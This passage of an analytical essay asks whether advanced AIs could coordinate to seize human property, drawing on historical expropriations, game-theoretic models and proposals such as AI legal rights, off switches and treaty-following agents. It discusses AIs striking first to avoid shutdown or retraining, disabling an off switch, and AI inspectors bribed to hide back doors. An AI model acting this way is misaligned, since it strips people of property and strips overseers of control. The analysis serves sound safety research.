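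Filan replied that the best AIs might rob the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. People can't copy themselves onto conquered land, so conquest could be more tempting for AIs. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own computers first. Small models may also remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, in which case the best AIs would have to replace the ones they had robbed.

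If the best AIs could offer the weaker ones a guarantee that both sides could verify, they would have an easier way to end the strike without protecting anybody else. Humans would then lose an ally each time another AI joined. AIs left outside will help to protect people only if admitting them is impractical, or if they doubt that the insiders' promises will last.

### War Communism

Human history offers some evidence about what happens to insiders when they rob outsiders, but Assadi's main case, War Communism in Russia, is not a good test. The economic collapse was severe. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) reconstructed Russia's national income from 1913 to 1928 and found that the economy did somewhat better in the First World War than earlier estimates suggested, and correspondingly worse in the civil war that followed. Income fell to a level not seen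 in Europe since medieval times. VoxEU's *Russia's national income, war and revolution, 1913-1928* puts premature deaths from conflict and famine at 13 million, or one in ten of the population.

The revised figures place more of the collapse in the years of Bolshevik rule, which helps Assadi's case, although they can't separate the effects of expropriation from those of the fighting. But 1914-1918-online's *Post-war Economies (Russian Empire)* describes how the Bolsheviks abolished all private enterprise and trade in their territory. That policy applied directly to farmers and factory owners, so they didn't have to infer from somebody else's fate that they might be next.

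The Bolsheviks abandoned War Communism in 1921 and let peasants and traders sell their goods again. By 1925, output in most sectors was back to its 1913 level, although most of the great landowners and industrialists had not got their property back. The recovery was partly due to peace, but it did not require restoring the rights of people who had merely owned things, as long as those doing the work could keep more of the proceeds.

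### Selective protection in Mexico

Mexico is a better test because its governments protected some owners' property and not others'. In *The Politics of Property Rights*, Haber, Razo and Maurer (2003) try to explain why political instability doesn't always cause economic stagnation. They study Mexico from 1876 to 1929, which includes the dictatorship of Porfirio Díaz and nearly two decades of revolution, civil war and coups. They argue that investors need security only for their own property, and that a government can provide it as a private good.

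Díaz had a commitment problem, since a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. *It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business*, Wasserman's (2005) review of three books, explains how Díaz made his promises to protect property credible. A law of 1897 let each state governor award one bank charter, which inevitably went to the governor's allies. Seizing the banks' assets would then have turned powerful governors against the government. Only two banks failed with losses to depositors under Díaz, and large factories replaced small family workshops. Many villages lost their land to big estates in the same years, but this does not seem to have stopped insiders from investing.

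The guarantees failed when power shifted during the civil war that began in 1913. The faction that eventually won shut down two-thirds of the banks and stole coin and bullion from several important ones. In the 1920s the new rulers needed finance as badly as Díaz had, so they made similar promises with new enforcers. A new national bank gave large loans to leading politicians, who therefore had a stake in its survival. In manufacturing, a labour federation helped protect the factories and got higher wages and job security for its members. It also supported the government in fraudulent elections and against armed rebels. Several of the old bankers returned and banking grew rapidly, but foreign creditors went unpaid.

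Mexico's experience supports the third premise over short periods, because insiders invested heavily while outsiders had little protection. Over longer periods it gives some support to Assadi. The bankers recovered their position because the new rulers needed banks. An obsolete AI whose protectors had lost power would be more like the foreign creditors, who had already handed over their money. Villagers' anger over lost land also helped to cause the revolution, so the insiders eventually suffered for what they had done to outsiders. AIs could ignore that risk if the people they robbed were too weak to revolt.

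### Cherokee removal and Tasmania

Guive Assadi's post discusses two cases in which a stronger society took nearly everything from a weaker one. It contrasts Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy. Jefferson wanted Native Americans to farm more intensively, so that they would need less land and the United States could take the rest. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, but white settlers still invaded their land, and Jackson abandoned the policy. Assadi blames racism and a lack of police to keep the settlers out, and regards the decision as irrational because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate.

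Historians also emphasise the demand for cotton land and the discovery of gold in Georgia, so the people who took the land had a good deal to gain. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the removal went ahead. Even Jefferson's policy would have taken most of the Cherokees' land, in what Assadi described to Filan as a "semi-coerced sale". Assadi thinks that policy was economically rational, though not necessarily just. If AIs adopted a similar policy, people might survive and still lose most of their property.

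Even if Assadi is right about the cost of removal, other outsiders imposed it. The western tribes had reason to fear being next and could fight, but there is little sign that white Americans came to doubt their own titles to land. That is what the third premise would predict. Likewise, if AIs robbed one group of humans, other humans might resist without the AIs coming to fear each other.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation was clearly rational for those who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had lost many technologies by the time Europeans arrived around 1800. Colonists killed many of them and moved most of the survivors to a small island, where most died. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. But a government envoy,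 George Augustus Robinson, spent the early 1830s persuading the remaining bands to give themselves up. Assadi also calls the Tasmanians basically extinct, apart from descendants of Tasmanian women and European seal hunters, a description that today's Aboriginal Tasmanians reject.

Assadi's main point about Tasmania is that the colonists had vastly better technology than the Tasmanians and had never shared a property system with them. AIs would start with a smaller advantage and, if they had property rights, in the same system as people. This could help protect people if AIs remained dependent on that system, but much less if they had moved their property to separate agreements by the time their advantage became as large as the colonists'.

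Assadi also argues that most conquests stop well short of total expropriation. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, which made Mexico easier to govern, and some Indian princes kept their lands until 1948. According to a story Assadi tells in the interview, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the population instead. In Mexico and China, the conquerors spared people who could help them rule or who produced something to tax. People living on their savings in an economy run by AIs might not be useful in either way.

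## Whether people could be parties to the same agreements

The bypass argument's fourth premise is that people would be outsiders to the AIs' agreements. This would be false only if people could use the technology and the AIs had a reason to include them.

### What people can use

Anyone with a key can use a public ledger, so a person can own coins, post a bond or demand one from an AI on the same terms as another AI could. But people are at a disadvantage in reading the code. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, having an AI search a smart contract for flaws cost little more than a dollar, while a person who signs a contract written by an AI may not know what is wrong with it. People could reduce this risk by using only simple, standard contracts that have held money safely for years.

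A key also gives its holder less than legal ownership does. Peter Salib, a law professor, gave Filan an example in episode 44 of the AXRP podcast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could legally empty a wallet belonging to a future GPT-6, and the law would treat the coins as already his. If AIs abandoned human law, a person with savings on a ledger would be in GPT-6's position. Their key would work until somebody stronger took it, and no court would order its return.

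People can also check some proofs that they could never have found. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Proof-checking software tests every step of a long proof, so a person who trusts the software and the computer running it can rely on the proof even if it is far beyond their own ability.

People still have to know what the proof establishes. The family in the Airlock example could understand every term of its contract. But a promise never to take anyone's property is much harder to write as a set of conditions on machines, sensors and accounts, and a person might not notice that the conditions left out one kind of theft.

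People can't offer AIs the same evidence about themselves, since a brain has no source code to publish. FairBot would raid any person it could prove nothing about. In the AXRP interview, Assadi suggests that AIs could simulate people too, using a digital copy of a brain, which nobody can make yet, or a model trained on human data. Filan expects simulating an AI to be much cheaper. Assadi replies that the extra cost might be a reason not to employ people, but is too small to justify excluding them when a lot of capital is at stake.

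This may not matter much in ordinary deals, because mainly the weaker party needs assurance. An AI that sells electricity to a person can ask for payment in advance, so it doesn't need to know what the person intends. The person needs to know what the AI will do, and the AI can supply evidence of that without getting any in return.

A jointly built successor is the hardest arrangement for people to join safely, because they may be unable to tell whether its design is a swindle. Some minds may be skilled enough to reject every swindler, but Yudkowsky and Soares, in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, think it extremely unlikely that human minds are.

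Suppose a person owns 10 units, and an AI proposes a successor that would give them 30. If the design is a swindle, they get nothing, so they should accept only if the chance that it is honest is above one in three. They can't judge that chance from the size of the offer, because a swindler will never have to pay and can promise 300 as easily as 30.

In a post, Guive Assadi agrees that less sophisticated parties might be unable to design or inspect a successor, and treats this as a limit on coordination in general, since AIs will differ in ability too. If so, some AIs would be left out along with people, though an upgrade might let those AIs catch up.

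### Amazon, ants, chickens and mice

Much of the dispute about whether such gaps in ability matter has relied on analogies. Assadi uses the analogy of Amazon and an ice cream seller who might not understand how Amazon works even after ten years of lessons. Filan takes the general point to be that each party gets the kinds of property and trade it can understand and need not understand the rest. Assadi agrees, provided both parties started in the same property system.

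The comparison depends mostly on that condition. The ice cream seller never had to persuade Amazon to include him in any agreement, because the law already protected him and a state stronger than Amazon enforced it. The comparison would bear on the fourth premise only if it showed that Amazon would include him in a private security pact after the police had gone.

Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that we would trade with ants if we could talk to them. This is a reply to a common argument that we shouldn't expect AIs to trade with us, since we don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which costs around $3. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, and that they would be even better at cleaning the insides of pipes. We can't force them to do this work. At best we can kill them and take their dirt and crumbs.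 But we can't trade for it either, because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, and an ant may not be able to keep a promise for five minutes.

AIs can talk to us, so we would not face the communication barrier that we face with ants. Filan worries that useful tasks might involve concepts beyond human understanding, but Grace points out that a worthwhile deal can be very simple. If ants could understand an offer of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

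Grace concedes that AIs may eventually do everything people can do, and that we would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. The ant analogy also depends on the weaker party having work to sell and almost nothing worth stealing. People living on their savings would have property worth stealing and no work to sell. Robbing a landowner would get AIs the land, whereas killing ants would lose us any work they could do, such as cleaning pipes.

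Filan argues that understanding a rule doesn't guarantee protection under it. Animals seem to grasp something like "don't kill me", yet people kill them in huge numbers. Assadi again answers that animals don't keep to the rule themselves, and thinks even chickens the size of dinosaurs would kill people. People could respect AIs' property, but Assadi is "not at all optimistic" about what would happen to them if they carried out terrorism against AIs instead.

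This reply assumes that AIs would value good behaviour from people. They might while people could still do damage, but they would have little reason to once people could harm them no more than chickens can harm us.

Assadi also points out that people eat pigs because pigs in particular are good food, whereas human bodies contain very little of the matter that people control. An AI that wanted raw materials would gain almost nothing by killing people, which is some reassurance about extinction, but it would gain a great deal by taking what they own.

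Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose founding laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares don't try to say when or how this would end, but predict the humans would soon hold almost all the power.

The prediction is surely right, partly because the residents could return to ordinary human law at once. The analogy therefore assumes that AIs would have a substitute for the law as good as the residents' substitute. The first two premises of the bypass argument have to establish this. The mice also own most of the city, whereas people may end up with only a small share of all property. Residents could more easily tolerate mice that owned a single warehouse, but would still need some reason to leave it alone.

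Human law protects some owners who can't understand it. A baby can inherit a house, and a guardian will manage it under a court's supervision. But the adults who run the courts were once babies themselves, and most love their own. AIs would never have been human babies or had any of their own, though developers might train them to care about people.

### Whether people are worth admitting

Suppose AIs could rob people without weakening the agreements among themselves. They would then gain by including people in those agreements only if the benefits, such as trade and avoiding a fight, were worth more than the property they could take. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade could be worth more for a long time. They want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them.

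The argument starts from a conflict between people and an AI that has somewhat different goals and is strong enough to have a chance of winning. Current law lets the AI's developer shut it down or retrain it, so the AI has a reason to strike first. The table lists the AI's payoff first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
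| **The AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the winner would have destroyed the courts, and perhaps everyone who could sue. Salib and Goldstein suggest starting with small deals that a court can enforce, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Each deal earns each side 3 points, and a party that breaks one has to pay damages. As long as neither attacks, they can keep trading, and after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it would have gained from a successful surprise attack.

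Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that people and AIs may put on later gains, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. That is true only if the parties are patient. If each values the next deal at 99% of the present one, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 points, so an attack is better however many deals they expect. Trade is better only if each values the next deal at more than 99.94% of the present one. For parties that trade every day, this means valuing next year at a little over 80% of this year, which is quite plausible. Parties that trade once a year would have to value next year at more than 99.94% of this year, which is much less plausible.

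Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack also remains an equilibrium after the change in the law. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking first is still the best response. They hope that granting AIs rights would help here too, by signalling that people intend to trade.

In the model, peace also requires trade to have no known end. If both sides know when people will run out of things to sell, an attack becomes worth more to the AI than the remaining trade once fewer than 1,667 deals are left. Expecting that attack removes the reason to keep the peace in the deal before it, and so on back to the first deal. The same would happen among AIs that knew when progress would stop.

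Salib and Goldstein therefore explain why human work might stay valuable. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she is better off paying an accountant $300 to do it in an hour. In the same way, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because it has more valuable uses for the chips. This works only if people don't need the scarce resource to live. If AIs were short of energy, keeping people alive would use up the resource they wanted.

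Even an AI that is short of chips might not pay a living wage. Suppose an hour on a chip earns an AI 50 units, and a technician needs 20 units to live on while making a repair. If the AI's robot would use a full chip-hour to make the repair, the AI hires the technician. If a better robot needs only a tenth of a chip-hour, the AI would pay the technician at most 5 units, which isn't enough to live on.

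Salib and Goldstein accept that if human work loses all its value, AIs will do best by seizing what people own. Trade gives AIs a reason to include people even if the AIs have reliable agreements with each other, but only while people have something to sell. Assadi relies on AIs' fear that their own property would be seized next. That fear can outlast human usefulness, but only if AIs can't fully protect themselves from each other. If people had nothing to sell and AIs didn't need them for their own security, neither trade nor fear would protect people.

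Shared investments might help a little. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. AIs that owned shares in the same companies as people might want to avoid a conflict that would damage those companies. But they could still cancel people's shares if they could do it without a fight.

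### An AI that represents people

People could send an AI to deal for them, as the inventors did in the NDAI scheme. It could read contracts, check proofs and inspect designs for a successor as fast as the other parties. AIs that insisted on reading a partner's code could read the code of this AI.

People would then have to judge the representative, which brings back the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. They could choose an older, simpler AI with a long record, or ask several AIs to check the same design. If each of three inspectors misses a back door 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But if one company trained all three in the same way, they may well overlook the same things, and the figure could be close to 20%. Inspectors that expected a share of the proceeds would also have a reason not to report a back door.

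Pay alone wouldn't keep an AI representative loyal. Suppose it guards property worth 100 units that earns 5 a year, and people pay it 1 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, that fee is worth 20 today. The other AIs could offer the representative 30 to step aside and still keep 70. To be sure of outbidding them, people would have to pay 5 a year, which is everything the property earns.

A representative that wanted its clients to keep their property would be much harder to bribe. To protect them after they had lost their own power, it would also need power of its own, such as computers and robots that the other AIs would rather not fight. It could then be a full party to the AIs' agreement, and people would be about as safe as the other insiders for as long as it stayed loyal. Its loyalty might not last over many generations, since Assadi expects the values of AIs to drift as new ones replace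 old ones. People would have to replace their representative from time to time to keep up with the other parties, and they would probably rely on the old one to choose the new one.

### Terms fixed while people still have bargaining power

People have the most bargaining power now, while they own the computers that AIs need. They could refuse to hand over control until AIs agreed to leave human property alone. But the AIs might break that promise once they were stronger, which is Fearon's commitment problem. Salib and Goldstein describe the same problem in reverse. If people merely promised not to shut AIs down, AIs would doubt the promise, because people would give something up by keeping it and get nothing in return. AIs would see much the same reason to break a promise to spare people who no longer produced anything.

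A threat might help keep the terms in force. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. This would harm AIs much more than people, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. They also point out that an off switch for a dangerous AI would be useful even if it often failed.

Suppose an AI owns 1,000 units and could take another 100 from people, but would lose everything if the switch worked. Robbery would lose it property on average if the switch works more than one time in eleven. As the AI grows richer it has more to lose, so a less reliable switch would be enough to deter it. However, a stronger AI would also be better at finding and disabling the switch, and might do so long before it planned to rob anyone.

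Salib and Goldstein would also try to slow the shift in power. Under their proposal, AIs would keep their legal rights only if they accepted certain duties. The law could forbid them from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. It could also require them to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much power an AI stood to gain from a violation, because the violation might do no immediate harm.

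This could work as long as AIs valued access to human courts. AIs that could enforce their contracts with each other by technical means would lose less if the courts shut them out, so the penalties would deter them less. People would therefore be better off if such duties took effect before AIs had working substitutes for the law.

### AIs built to obey treaties

The protection might last longer if AIs were built to want to keep to the terms. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states use AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. For example, two states could sign a treaty against taking foreigners' property without compensation. If an official then ordered an agent to seize a foreign-owned data centre, the agent would check the order against the treaty and refuse.

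The agents would have to interpret the treaty for themselves. They could apply the Vienna Convention, the main international agreement on how to read treaties, or the treaty could set its own rules and name a body to settle disputes. The proposal covers only agents that states use and leaves private owners' agents for later.

States would be the parties to such a treaty, so individuals would not have to read any code or have anything to sell. An agent built to refuse to break the treaty would go on refusing even after it became stronger than the people who built it. The duties Salib and Goldstein describe rely instead on outside penalties, which a strong enough AI could ignore.

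The agents would still protect people only as far as the treaty's text did. States can amend treaties or withdraw from them, and AIs that dominated governments could have the text changed without any agent disobeying it. They might also find loopholes, which *Treaty-Following AI* lists among the main obstacles. For instance, a 99% tax on human property might not count as taking it. The treaty would also have to require agents to build the same restraint into every AI they created, and provide some way to deal with AIs that other people built without that restraint.

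All this assumes that developers can make an AI reliably obey a text. Filan raises a similar point about Assadi's proposal, which expects developers to train AIs that willingly hand over their wages. Filan argues that if people could do that, they would need property rights much less to keep themselves safe. Assadi answers that the first AIs will probably be easy to align, and that people will come to rely on property rights later, as AIs' values drift. The same drift could weaken an AI's obedience to treaties, perhaps around the time people had nothing left to sell.
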